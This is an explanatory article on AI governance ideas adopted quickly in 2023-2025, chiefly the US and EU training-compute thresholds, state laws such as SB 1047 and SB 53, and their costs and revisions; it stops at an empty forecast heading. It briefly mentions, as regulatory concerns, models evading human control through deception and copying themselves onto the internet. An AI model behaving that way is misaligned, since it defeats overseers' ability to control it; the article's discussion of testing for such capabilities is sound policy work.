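# AI governance ideas that were adopted quickly and later contested or revised

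## How AI policy ideas move from research into rules

AI governance covers the laws, company policies and official advice that shape how people build and use artificial intelligence. Many of its ideas start in research papers, essays or think-tank reports, but few of them became policy before 2023. Between 2023 and 2025, governments and companies adopted several within months or a few years of their first appearance. Many of these were soon contested or revised, as critics disputed the evidence, companies loosened their promises, and a new US administration revoked rules its predecessor had written.

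Five groups of ideas stand out. The United States and the European Union attached legal duties to AI models trained with more than a fixed amount of computation. Officials and companies acted on early claims that AI could help people make biological weapons. AI companies published responsible scaling policies, which tie the development or release of more capable models to safeguards. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress called for a Manhattan Project for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at all or nearly all mental tasks. In 2025 the US government issued a rule on AI chip exports worldwide.

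### The policy window of 2023

Political scientists use the term "policy window" for a period when public attention, a ready proposal and a willing government coincide. For AI, the window opened after OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. At a hearing on 16 May 2023, Senator Josh Hawley said that senators could not have held it a year earlier because the technology "had not burst into public consciousness" (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Oversight of A.I.*, 2024).

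The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. More than 31,000 people have signed it. The laboratories did not pause, but the letter also asked for other measures, including new regulators, an auditing system and the tracking of "large pools of computational capability". On 30 May, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) made public a second open letter, a single sentence that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Its signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

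At the May hearing, a general worry turned into specific proposals. Senator John Kennedy asked each witness for two or three reforms in plain English. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, named three: an agency to license the most capable systems, a set of tests for dangerous capabilities, and independent audits. Senator Jon Ossoff asked how a law would define the systems it covered. Altman answered that a threshold based on the amount of computation would be the easiest way, though perhaps not the best, and that the threshold would have to go up or down over time. He preferred thresholds based on capability, such as the ability to manipulate people's beliefs or help create new biological agents, which he called "harder to do, but I think more accurate". Christina Montgomery of IBM argued for regulating particular uses of AI rather than the underlying technology. The psychologist Gary Marcus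 asked for a safety review before wide release, like the one for new drugs.

On 21 July 2023, the White House announced in *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) that seven companies had made commitments including internal and external testing of their systems before release. It added that officials were already drafting an executive order. Four days later the Senate Judiciary Committee held its fifth AI hearing of the year, by the law firm Crowell & Moring's count in *The Future is Here* (2023). President Biden signed the executive order on 30 October. On 1 November, at a summit at Bletchley Park in England, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed on *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government. The declaration warned of "serious, even catastrophic,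 harm" from the most capable models and said that the developers of those models had a particular responsibility for safety testing. British ministers told the UK Parliament that they had used the months before the summit to encourage leading companies to publish their safety policies.

Some senators saw danger in this pace. Richard Durbin reminded colleagues that the Senate's founders had designed it to slow things down. Kennedy asked the witnesses to assume that many members of Congress do not understand AI, and that this might not keep them from regulating it. Legislators who do not understand AI need proposals that somebody else has already worked out, and a number or a named test is far easier to write into a document than a general warning. This probably helped computation thresholds and capability tests gain adoption, however strong or weak the evidence for them was, though one hearing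 is not enough to establish this.

### Training compute and the FLOP

Developers train an AI model by repeatedly adjusting its parameters, the numbers inside the model that determine its output, until its predictions improve. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes. It is counted in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single calculation such as an addition or multiplication. FLOP per second, by contrast, measures how fast a chip works. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, compares compute to the distance a car travels and FLOP per second to its speed.

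For language models a rule of thumb gives a good estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) explain in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission, why training a model takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word). Processing the token takes roughly two operations per parameter. Computing how to correct the parameters afterwards takes about twice as many, which adds four.

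Take Llama 3.1 405B, a model that Meta released in 2024. According to Meta's paper, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), it has 405 billion parameters and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

Meta reports the same figure, which is above the EU's threshold of 10^25 and below the US order's threshold of 10^26. Erben and colleagues got 4.06 × 10^25, about 6 percent more, in a more detailed calculation that includes the extra computation long texts require. An error of that size matters only for a model very close to a threshold.

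The result can also be checked by multiplying the number of chips by their top speed, the training time and the share of top speed they reach in practice. Meta used 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips, each capable of nearly 10^15 FLOP per second. If they ran at 40 percent of that speed (Erben and colleagues give 20 to 60 percent as typical), the training would have taken about 67 days, which fits the two to four months such runs usually last.

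Training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, took 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP, according to *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). Llama 3.1 405B needed about 120 times as much. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, it takes about 17 months to grow tenfold, which is the gap between the European and American thresholds.

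The arithmetic is easy, but deciding what to count is harder. Some models, which engineers call mixture-of-experts models, use only a small part of their parameters for each token. *UberWeb* (2026) lists one such model, Trinity Large, with 400 billion parameters, of which 13 billion are active at a time, and 17 trillion training tokens. With the active parameters, the formula gives 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Using all 400 billion would give 4.1 × 10^25 and wrongly place the model above the European threshold. Erben and colleagues therefore recommend counting only active parameters. There is also no agreed standard for which stages of development to include. Most published estimates cover only the final run of pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a very large body of data. The EU AI Act also counts later steps such as fine-tuning, which is further training on narrower material.

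Regulators like compute because a developer can estimate it before training starts and outsiders can check it afterwards without seeing the model. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) adds that AI chips are physical objects from a handful of suppliers, which makes them easier to control than data or algorithms. The paper set out this case at length in February 2024, more than three months after the US order.

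### Capability evaluations

A capability evaluation is a test of what a model can do, especially whether it can help cause serious harm. The simplest evaluations are exams. MMLU, a common benchmark, consists of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, and developers have also run their models on tests for humans such as the SAT. Other evaluations test for danger. At the Senate hearing, Altman gave the example of checking whether a model can copy itself and get out onto the internet. In research on biological weapons, researchers usually measure uplift, which is how much access to a model improves a person's performance on a task compared with other resources, such as the internet. Measuring uplift requires human participants and a comparison group, so it is slower and more expensive than running a multiple-choice exam.

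One reason to consider compute, rather than rely only on testing, is that nobody can test a model until some version of it exists. However, compute is a poor guide to particular abilities. As compute grows, a model's average prediction error falls fairly smoothly, but skill at a given task can appear late and abruptly. Early versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on an arithmetic test, and scores jumped only at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers attribute such jumps to all-or-nothing scoring, which hides gradual progress. That may make little difference to a regulator, since often all that matters is whether the model gets the dangerous step right.

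A model that passes its tests may still have dangerous capabilities, because testers may not have found the prompt that reveals them, and later fine-tuning can add new ones with very little compute. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* is fairly optimistic that testing will catch many dangerous capabilities before release, but acknowledges that some could be missed. It proposes using a compute threshold as a first filter, then applying closer scrutiny, including evaluations, to the models above it.

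### What adoption can mean

The legal force of a policy idea depends on whether it appears in a statute, a company's promise or a committee's advice. Binding law creates duties that a state can enforce. Under the EU AI Act, providers of general-purpose models (models that can do a wide range of tasks) who break the rules face fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (European Commission guidelines, 2025). The Commission can also order a model off the market. Both powers apply from 2 August 2026. US executive orders and export rules are also binding law, but they are less durable than a statute because a new administration can withdraw them without a vote in Congress.

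Voluntary company policies depend on the company to keep them. The promises of July 2023 came with no fines and no regulator to enforce them. The same is true of a responsible scaling policy in its original form, which the company that wrote it can rewrite. An official recommendation obliges nobody until a government or legislature acts on it. The call for an AGI Manhattan Project is in this category, and the Bletchley Declaration more or less is too, since governments "resolve" and "encourage" in it but take on no enforceable duty.

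A voluntary document can have considerable legal weight. Companies can choose whether to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models. Those that sign can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act, and the Commission may count their commitments in their favour when it sets a fine. Companies that do not sign have to demonstrate compliance in some other way and can expect more requests for information.

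### What can go wrong afterwards

The mildest challenge to a rule is criticism, which leaves its text unchanged. Erben and colleagues, for instance, write that the link between pre-training compute and capability has weakened, but the EU's threshold of 10^25 was still in force when they wrote. Amendment goes further by changing the text, though it is not necessarily a sign of failure. The AI Act itself provides for updates to its threshold, and Altman had told senators that any such number would have to change. Repeal removes the rule altogether, as President Trump did with Biden's order in January 2025. Repeal alone reveals little about the research behind a rule, because a new government can end a policy whose reasoning nobody has refuted.

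Quiet neglect is harder to document. Nobody withdraws the idea, but its supporters stop pressing for it and officials stop acting on it. Altman's proposed licensing agency is an imperfect example, because Congress never created it. The theme of Altman's Senate testimony in May 2025 was the American spirit of innovation, and Fortune (2025) described the testimony as "worlds away" from that of 2023.

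### Six questions for each case

The same questions apply to every case:

- What did the proponents claim?
- What evidence existed on the day of adoption?
- Which caveats had the authors stated by then?
- How long did adoption take?
- What did critics later dispute, and on what grounds?
- What changed as a result?

The second question guards against hindsight. Even if a 2025 study shows that a 2023 claim was wrong, judging whether the people who acted in 2023 were careless requires knowing what they could have read at the time. The question about caveats separates mistakes in the research from mistakes in its use. Altman's answer to Ossoff, for example, included a proposal, a doubt about whether it was the best one, and a warning that the number would not last. If a legislature then fixes a number and makes no provision for changing it, the advice is not at fault. Speed is hard to measure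 because ideas rarely have a single starting date. Biden's order came 167 days after Altman's remark about a compute threshold, but the signatories of the pause letter had asked for the tracking of computing power two months before the hearing, and neither date proves where the drafters of the order got the idea.

All five cases are here because people contested them, so they cannot show how often quick adoption goes wrong. The set leaves out ideas that were adopted quickly without dispute, as well as ideas that governments considered for a decade and still got wrong. Estimating the failure rate would require a full list of the AI proposals that governments and companies adopted in these years, including those that succeeded without attracting attention, and a comparison group of proposals adopted more slowly.

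## The 2023 US order's reporting threshold of 10^26 operations

President Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* on 30 October 2023. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a paper by researchers at the Institute for Law & AI and the RAND Corporation, the order contained the first working example of a compute threshold. The threshold takes up a few lines of the order's 36 pages, which also cover workers, civil rights and consumer protection. A company that crossed the threshold had to report to the government, but it did not need permission to train or release the model.

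### Who had to report, and what

The order gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days, until 28 January 2024, to start requiring reports under the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence. Companies had to report if they were developing, or showed an intent to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". The order defined such a model largely by what it could do. It needed broad training data, at least tens of billions of parameters, and strong performance at tasks that pose a serious security risk, such as helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, automating cyberattacks or evading human control through deception. Safeguards against misuse did not exempt a model from the definition.

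A company cannot tell from such a definition whether a model it has not yet trained will count. The order therefore set interim thresholds until the Commerce Department wrote its own technical conditions. A model counted if its training took more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations (10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences). Because the thresholds included integer operations, a developer could not avoid the rule by training in integer arithmetic.

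Companies had to give the government information on:

- training under way or planned, and how they protected it against sophisticated attackers;
- who owned and held the model's weights (its trained parameters), and how securely;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for flaws and dangerous behaviour.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology was to write guidance for those tests. Until it did, a company had to report results only from tests it had already run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influence over real or virtual events, and self-replication.

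The order also required anyone who acquired, built or possessed a large computing cluster to report its location and total computing power. This applied to clusters in a single data centre with network links faster than 100 gigabits per second and a theoretical maximum of at least 10^20 operations per second. At about 10^15 operations per second for each Nvidia H100 chip, that is roughly 100,000 chips, or fewer if one counts the chip's faster low-precision arithmetic. Meta used far fewer, 16,384, for Llama 3.1 405B, but at 40 percent of their top speed those chips could have reached 10^26 operations in about six months. A developer could therefore cross the model threshold on a cluster that nobody had to report.

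Newspapers and trade sites sometimes confused the order's threshold for model training, measured in total operations, with its threshold for computing clusters, measured in operations per second. The Star's *How do you know when AI is powerful enough to be dangerous?* (2024) and CIO Dive both gave 10^26 as operations per second, which is a million times the order's threshold for clusters.

Commerce was supposed to replace these figures and then update them "as needed on a regular basis". It proposed a rule on foreign customers of US cloud companies on 29 January 2024 and one on the general reporting duty on 11 September 2024. Neither rule was final when President Trump revoked the order, so the temporary figures stayed in place for the almost 15 months that the order was in force.

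### Proposals before the order

The idea of regulating AI by training compute already had a small literature by October 2023. The notes to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* list much of it, and the main items, in order, are these:

- **March 2023.** Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* sets out how inspectors could check compliance with rules on large training runs. Chips would save occasional snapshots of a model's weights, developers would keep records that let inspectors verify the training, and authorities would track chips through the supply chain. The paper is about enforcing a limit, wherever a government might set it.
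- **19 April.** Matheny (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence*, testimony to a Senate subcommittee by the president of RAND, proposed using the Defense Production Act to make companies report large clusters, training runs and trained models. His example for training runs was more than 10^27 "bit operations".
- **22 and 25 May.** OpenAI suggested a threshold based on capability, or on resources such as compute, as a starting point for overseeing far more powerful systems. Microsoft said that compute might be "the best option on offer today", but called it "imperfect in several ways and unlikely to be durable into the future".
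- **July.** Markus Anderljung and colleagues, in *Frontier AI Regulation*, discussed compute as one of several ways to define which models a regulator should cover. They warned that better algorithms would reduce the compute needed for a dangerous model. Gillian Hadfield and colleagues proposed a national registry of large models, with a threshold slightly above GPT-4.
- **19 September.** Alstott (2023), in *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies*, testimony to another Senate subcommittee by a RAND scientist, suggested 10^26 operations.
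- **20 October.** Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed that cloud providers identify customers who train very large models, with a threshold at about the level of the models then current.

The order resembles the two RAND testimonies more than it does the academic papers. Matheny had named the same legal authority and the same things to be reported 194 days before Biden signed the order. Alstott had proposed the same threshold of 10^26 operations 41 days before the signing, but for a different purpose. Under that proposal, developers above the threshold would have had to secure their models against theft and submit to an independent assessment, and models that failed could have been held back. The order required developers only to describe their security and report test results.

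Matheny's short statement does not define its unit, so his figure of 10^27 may not be ten times the order's threshold. US chip export rules at the time multiplied each operation by the number of bits in the numbers involved. If Matheny counted that way, his figure equals about 6 × 10^25 ordinary 16-bit operations, a little below the order's threshold.

Both witnesses had held posts at the White House before joining RAND. How much of the order RAND wrote is disputed. Senator Ted Cruz (2024), the ranking Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to Matheny in September 2024 citing a Politico report that RAND staff had supplied "substantial" written drafts and had been especially involved in section 4, which contains the threshold. A RAND spokesperson had described the work as initial recommendations for some provisions. Cruz also wrote that the order included all six of Alstott's recommendations.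 This is overstated, because the reporting rule includes no independent assessment and no means of holding back an unsafe model. Still, the recommendations and the order are close enough in substance and timing that the figure probably reached the order through advisers who knew the officials rather than through a published analysis.

### Why 10^26

Officials gave only a brief public explanation of the number. A senior administration official told reporters that the threshold "will not catch any system currently on the market" (CIO Dive). Paul Scharre of the think tank CNAS, who attended a briefing on the order, reported that officials had set the figure to miss current models but probably catch the next generation (CNAS 2023). Alstott had briefly given much the same reason, describing 10^26 as several times larger than any previous AI system.

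Will Henshall's article for TIME, *Why Biden's AI Executive Order Only Goes So Far* (2023), cited Epoch AI's estimate that training GPT-4 had taken about a fifth of the threshold, and its finding that training compute had been doubling every six months. At that pace, compute grows fivefold in 14 months, so the leading developers would have reached 10^26 operations in the spring of 2024, counting from GPT-4's release in March 2023.

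The threshold is a reasonable way to choose which companies should send reports, but neither RAND witness offered evidence that models become dangerous at 10^26 operations. In September 2023 the Future Society, a think tank, proposed the same number for a different purpose, as the level above which governments should prohibit development. A campaign group and one paper proposed a ban from 10^24, a hundred times lower. These proposals differed mainly in how much regulation to impose, and there was no agreed measurement to settle the level at which it should start.

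The limits of the approach were publicly known when Biden signed the order. Warnings from Microsoft and from Anderljung and colleagues had appeared months earlier, and Scharre called compute a "crude proxy" for capability the same week. The order accounted for these limits by making the figure provisional and giving Commerce the power to change it.

### The fuller analysis came later

Sastry and colleagues published their paper on computing power in February 2024, 107 days after the order, so officials could not have relied on the published version. They argue that governments can use compute to see who is developing what, steer resources towards beneficial projects, and enforce rules. They also warn that careless controls could invade privacy, impose economic costs and concentrate power, and they suggest excluding small-scale computing from controls. All this is consistent with a reporting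 rule for the largest models, but their case for using compute as a point of control would support a threshold of 10^25 or 10^27 operations just as well.

*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* followed in November 2024, more than a year after adoption, and a later version covers the repeal. It comes closest to a manual for writing a threshold. The paper discusses using compute as a first filter, setting several thresholds with different duties, and setting a lower threshold for models whose weights anyone can download, because their developer cannot withdraw them. It also suggests a safety buffer, with duties starting below the level that causes concern, because later improvements can raise a model's capabilities as much as a 5- to 30-fold increase in training compute would. But the first open question in its closing list is how much training compute corresponds to future systems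 of concern. A government would need to answer this to justify any particular number on grounds of danger.

The same article gives evidence that a fixed threshold quickly becomes outdated. It cites an estimate that better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given level of language-model performance about every 8.4 months, with a plausible range of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Over the life of the order, that rate would have let a developer match a 10^26-operation model from October 2023 with around 3 × 10^25 operations. The range implies a twofold to nearly tenfold reduction in compute.

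Most of the detailed analysis came after the threshold was adopted. Before October 2023, researchers had explained why compute was convenient to regulate and how inspectors might verify it, and had said that any number would need revising. Neither this earlier work nor the later papers gave a worked-out argument for 10^26.

### California's SB 1047 and the veto

California's legislature was the first in any state to pass a bill that used the federal figure. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced Senate Bill 1047 in February 2024, and it covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The bill would have gone well beyond reporting by requiring developers to write and follow safety protocols and be able to shut a model down. The state's attorney general could have sued them.

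The bill that the legislature passed also required the training compute to have cost more than $100 million. *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, which Harned wrote for the law firm Fenwick, cites a rough estimate by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark that training with 10^26 operations would cost $70 million to $100 million. At first, then, the two tests would have covered nearly the same models. As computing became cheaper, the cost test would have exempted more of the models just above 10^26. The bill also applied to models made by fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million.

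Opponents attacked the 10^26 threshold as well as the duties. KSL's *When AI is powerful enough to be dangerous* reported that the venture capitalist Ben Horowitz had asked what would happen if curing cancer required a model of that size. The story also reported that people who had written such rules considered them an imperfect starting point.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his veto message he wrote that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill imposed strict standards on even the basic functions of large models, regardless of where people used them or whether they made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. Newsom said he wanted rules based on empirical evidence about AI systems and their capabilities,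 and he asked a group of academic experts to help develop them.

The first of these objections applies to compute thresholds in general, including those in the federal order and SB 1047. But the message gave no example of a harmful model that the threshold had missed or a harmless one that it had caught, and could hardly have done so, because no known model exceeded it.

### Whether any model had crossed the line

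According to the Institute for Law & AI's article, which relied on Epoch AI's lists from summer 2024, no known model exceeded 10^26 operations. Epoch AI estimated GPT-4 at 2.1 × 10^25. Llama 3.1 405B, at 3.8 × 10^25, was also well below the threshold. KSL reported in September that no publicly available model met California's version of the test.

Grok 3 is the first released model that Epoch AI's estimates place clearly above the threshold, at several times 10^26 operations. Elon Musk's company xAI launched it on 17 February 2025, four weeks after the repeal. Musk had announced in early January that its pre-training was complete, so the training run probably crossed 10^26 while the order was still in force. Other companies may also have crossed the threshold before the repeal with models they had not released or described, since developers rarely publish their training compute.

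As a result, nobody could observe how well the threshold separated risky models from safe ones. Developers also reached it later than the doubling rate in Henshall's article suggests. Grok 3 came out 23 months after GPT-4, rather than 14. Because the reporting rule also covered planned training, officials could learn of a model before it existed, so the slow start was not a defect in the rule. It is much harder to judge whether the reports were useful to officials, because the government did not publish them.

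### Repeal without a finding against the threshold

Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, through Executive Order 14148, *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*). Biden's AI order was one of dozens on the list, which covered many subjects. A second order, issued three days later and published in the Federal Register (2025) on 31 January, directed officials to review every rule and action taken under the revoked order. It required them to suspend, revise or rescind any that conflicted with the new policy of removing barriers to American leadership in AI.

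Republicans decided to repeal the order before there was any evidence about how the threshold worked. The party promised repeal in its July 2024 platform, saying the order hindered innovation and imposed left-wing ideas. In his letter two months later, Cruz accused the administration of seeking to control speech through AI safety standards and of protecting established AI companies. The letter never mentions 10^26 or training compute. Evidence such as figures on what the reports cost companies to prepare could support the complaint about innovation, but the letter contains no such figures.

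The repeal was therefore political, in that it concerned how far the government should oversee AI at all. This does not mean the threshold was sound, since an administration that shared Biden's aims might still have raised it or replaced it with a capability test. The Commerce Department had the authority to do either.

Events in 2026 make it even harder to interpret the repeal as a judgment on reporting. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) says that the Trump administration spent its first year dismantling Biden's AI safety work, then began negotiating its own arrangement with the leading companies as models became more capable. By May, Fortune (2026) was reporting that Trump's team was close to adopting many Biden-era policies. The order Trump signed in June provides for classified government review of the most capable models up to 30 days before release. An earlier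 draft allowed 90 days, according to Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026), but Trump reportedly feared that it would hold American companies back against Chinese competitors. The Congressional Research Service describes the oversight as voluntary and says that some of the order's tasks resemble those in Biden's.

### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

States continued to use the 10^26 threshold after the veto of SB 1047 and the repeal of the federal order. On 29 September 2025, exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 53, which defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with the same figure and a $100 million threshold for compute costs. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December, she and the legislature agreed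 on amendments that brought its definitions close to California's.

| Rule | Compute test | Financial test | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | More than 10^26 operations | None | Ended 20 January 2025 |
| SB 1047, as passed | More than 10^26 operations | Training compute costing over $100 million | Veto, 29 September 2024 |
| SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | Annual revenue over $500 million, for the heavier duties | In force since 1 January 2026 |
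| RAISE Act, as amended | More than 10^26 operations | Annual revenue over $500 million | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |

Newsom's change of position suggests that he objected less to the threshold than to the duties it triggered. SB 53 still selects models by size, regardless of where people use them. Those were two of his reasons for the veto, but the new duties are lighter. Large developers must publish a safety framework, and all developers of frontier models must report critical safety incidents.

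The revenue test reserves the heavier duties for companies that can afford compliance staff. It does not affect which models the law covers, whereas the cost test it replaced would change coverage as chips became cheaper. However, a new company with billions in investment but few sales can train a model as large as any and escape the heavier duties. SB 53 also counts later fine-tuning and other substantial modifications toward its 10^26 threshold, along with the original training run. The federal order did not specify whether such modifications counted.

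California's law also requires the state's Department of Technology to review each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether the definitions of frontier model and large developer still fit, and to send its recommendations to the legislature. Some evidence supports a fixed schedule. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites a study which found that US federal agencies were more likely to review their rules when the law set a clear interval. Biden's order set no interval, but it let the Commerce Department change the threshold, whereas in California the legislature has to pass a new law to do so.

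The first review can consider whether 10^26 is still a suitable threshold. If training compute has kept growing fivefold a year since GPT-4, leading models passed 2.6 × 10^27 operations in the spring of 2026, about 26 times the threshold. Officials chose 10^26 in 2023 because it was just above the compute used to train models at the time, and that reason no longer holds.

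## The EU AI Act's threshold of 10^25 operations

The European Union set its threshold at a tenth of the American one. Biden's order required only reports, but the EU AI Act also requires the provider of a model trained with more than 10^25 operations to test the model, reduce its risks and secure it against attackers. Negotiators agreed on the figure in December 2023, and it is still the law.

### What the law presumes

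The EU AI Act places stricter duties on "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". A model belongs in this class if it has high-impact capabilities, which the Act's preamble (Recital 111) defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (European Commission, *Article 51*). The count includes pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data.

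All providers of general-purpose models have some transparency and copyright duties, with exemptions for open-source models. Two days after the political deal, Philipp Hacker, a law professor at European University Viadrina, listed the additional duties for systemic-risk models in *Statement on the AI Act Trilogue Results* (2023). He wrote that providers must evaluate these models with state-of-the-art methods, run adversarial tests, manage the risks they find, and protect both the models and their physical infrastructure. Providers must also track serious incidents, according to IAPP's *EU reaches deal on world's first comprehensive AI regulation*.

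Under Article 52, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. *Recital 112*, a part of the Act's preamble reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, explains that providers usually know before training ends because they allocate the compute in advance.

A provider can contest the presumption when it notifies the Commission, but it has to show that, because of its specific characteristics, the model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 require the provider to base this argument on the model's capabilities (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025). Poor results on demanding benchmarks would be relevant evidence, though a small number of users probably would not be.

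The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13 Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models* reproduces the list of factors the Commission must consider, which starts with the number of parameters, the quality or size of the data set, and training compute. The Act's preamble also mentions the number of users, the model's autonomy and the tools it can use. After six months, a provider with new reasons can ask the Commission to reconsider the designation.

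The threshold therefore determines who has the burden of proof. If a model is above 10^25 operations, the provider must show that it does not belong in the class. Otherwise, the Commission must show that it does.

Article 51 also obliges the Commission to change the figure by delegated act "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art. A delegated act is a rule that the Commission writes under a power granted in a law, and it takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states' governments, objects. The article gives better algorithms and more efficient hardware as examples of developments that could require a change. California's SB 53 requires a review every year, but Article 51 sets no review date, so the Commission can decide when to consider a change.

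### From 10^26 to 10^25 in nine days

The Commission's original 2021 proposal for the Act sorted AI systems by the risk of their uses. The Parliament and the Council later added the chapter on general-purpose models, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). By October 2023, negotiators seemed close to agreeing on a tiered approach, with strict duties for only the most powerful models. The Parliament had given up its plan for uniform rules covering all general-purpose models to get that far, according to Taylor Wessing's *AI Act at risk* (2023).

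The talks then stalled. On 10 November, Germany, France and Italy rejected tighter regulation of these models, as Bareis (2023) reported. Germany and France feared that it would disadvantage their own developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Interpreting the EU's Political Agreement on the AI Act*.

Spain, which then held the Council's rotating presidency, circulated a compromise on 28 November. Under the text, in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), the law would presume that a model had high-impact capabilities above 10^26 operations and a significant effect on the EU market once it had 10,000 registered business users. The presidency did not explain either number. Biden had signed an order with the same compute figure 29 days earlier, so the drafters may well have borrowed it. Three days before the ambassadors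 were due to discuss the compromise, France, Germany and Italy still did not support the Spanish approach, Agence Europe's *Spanish Presidency of EU Council fine-tunes its compromise on foundation models* reported.

The final talks began on 6 December and took more than 22 hours to produce a deal on general-purpose models. On 7 December, Open Future's *Final compromise language on GPAI systems and open source emerges* (2023) relayed a report by the news site Euractiv that the compute threshold was now 10^25 operations. The number of business users had become one factor in designating individual models.

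It is unclear exactly how the negotiators arrived at the lower figure. Commission officials told journalists the following Monday that 10^25 was an initial threshold meant to catch the leading models of the time, according to TechCrunch's *EU says incoming rules for general purpose AIs can evolve over time*. The Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) likewise gives the aim as "to capture the most advanced models".

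The Spanish text set the threshold at 10^26, which no known model had reached. This contradicted the text's own definition of high-impact capabilities as those of the most advanced models. At 10^25, the presumption of high-impact capabilities covered GPT-4 and a few other models.

This probably explains why the EU threshold is a tenth of the American one, since American officials had deliberately set theirs above existing models. Neither the EU nor the US published evidence that models become dangerous at its chosen threshold.

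Some critics thought even the lower figure was too high. Hacker wanted 10^24, which would have covered GPT-3.5 and the chatbots Claude and Bard, and urged the Commission to make the change by delegated act. Hacker argued that these models already posed systemic risks, including help with malware and biological or chemical terrorism. Citing a study by the Future Society, Hacker estimated that compliance would cost roughly 1 percent of total development costs for models of this size. That answers the objection that a lower threshold would be unaffordable, but Hacker's statement contains no measurement showing that the risks begin at 10^24 either.

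The legislators acknowledged some of this uncertainty in the Act. Recital 111 calls compute "one of the relevant approximations" for capability and says the threshold should be adjusted over time and supplemented with benchmarks. It also says thresholds should be "strong predictors" of a model's capabilities and systemic risk. When the negotiators chose 10^25, nobody had shown that it met this standard.

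### What it costs to reach each threshold

Jack Clark, the Anthropic co-founder, worked out in 2024 what the two thresholds meant in money. Clark, in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, assumed that a developer trains on Nvidia H100 chips using 8-bit arithmetic, at which each chip can perform about 2 × 10^15 operations per second. The chips run at 40 percent of that speed and cost $2 an hour each. For 10^25 operations, the steps are:

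- 2 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 8 × 10^14 operations per chip per second
- 8 × 10^14 × 3,600 = 2.88 × 10^18 operations per chip per hour
- 10^25 ÷ (2.88 × 10^18) ≈ 3.47 million chip-hours
- 3.47 million × $2 ≈ $6.9 million

Clark then multiplied by 1.5 to allow for bugs and hardware failures, which gave $10.4 million for 10^25 operations. At the same rate, 10^26 operations would cost $104 million.

Both costs double if the training uses 16-bit arithmetic, as many developers did at the time, because an H100 is only half as fast in that format. Clark also estimated that 10^26 operations would cost $119 million on Nvidia's older A100 chips, at 60 percent of their top speed and 80 cents an hour per chip, before any allowance for failures. The estimates leave out salaries, data and earlier experiments, but they are enough to show that the European threshold was within reach of a well-funded start-up in 2024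 and that the American one required a budget few companies had.

From this, Clark predicted that the EU would have to regulate far more companies and systems than it had expected when drafting the law. Probably very few companies had spent $100 million on one training run, but many had spent more than $10 million. Clark guessed that these included the French developer Mistral, with its recent Mistral Large model.

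*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) cites Epoch AI data showing that about 30 publicly available models exceeded 10^25 operations by April 2025, and two exceeded 10^26. At the end of 2023, four models were above the European threshold. This growth supports Clark's view that the lower threshold would soon catch many systems. It is weaker evidence about the number of companies affected, since one developer can release several models. In its 2024 explanation, the Commission still spoke of "a handful of companies".

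### A forecast to 2028

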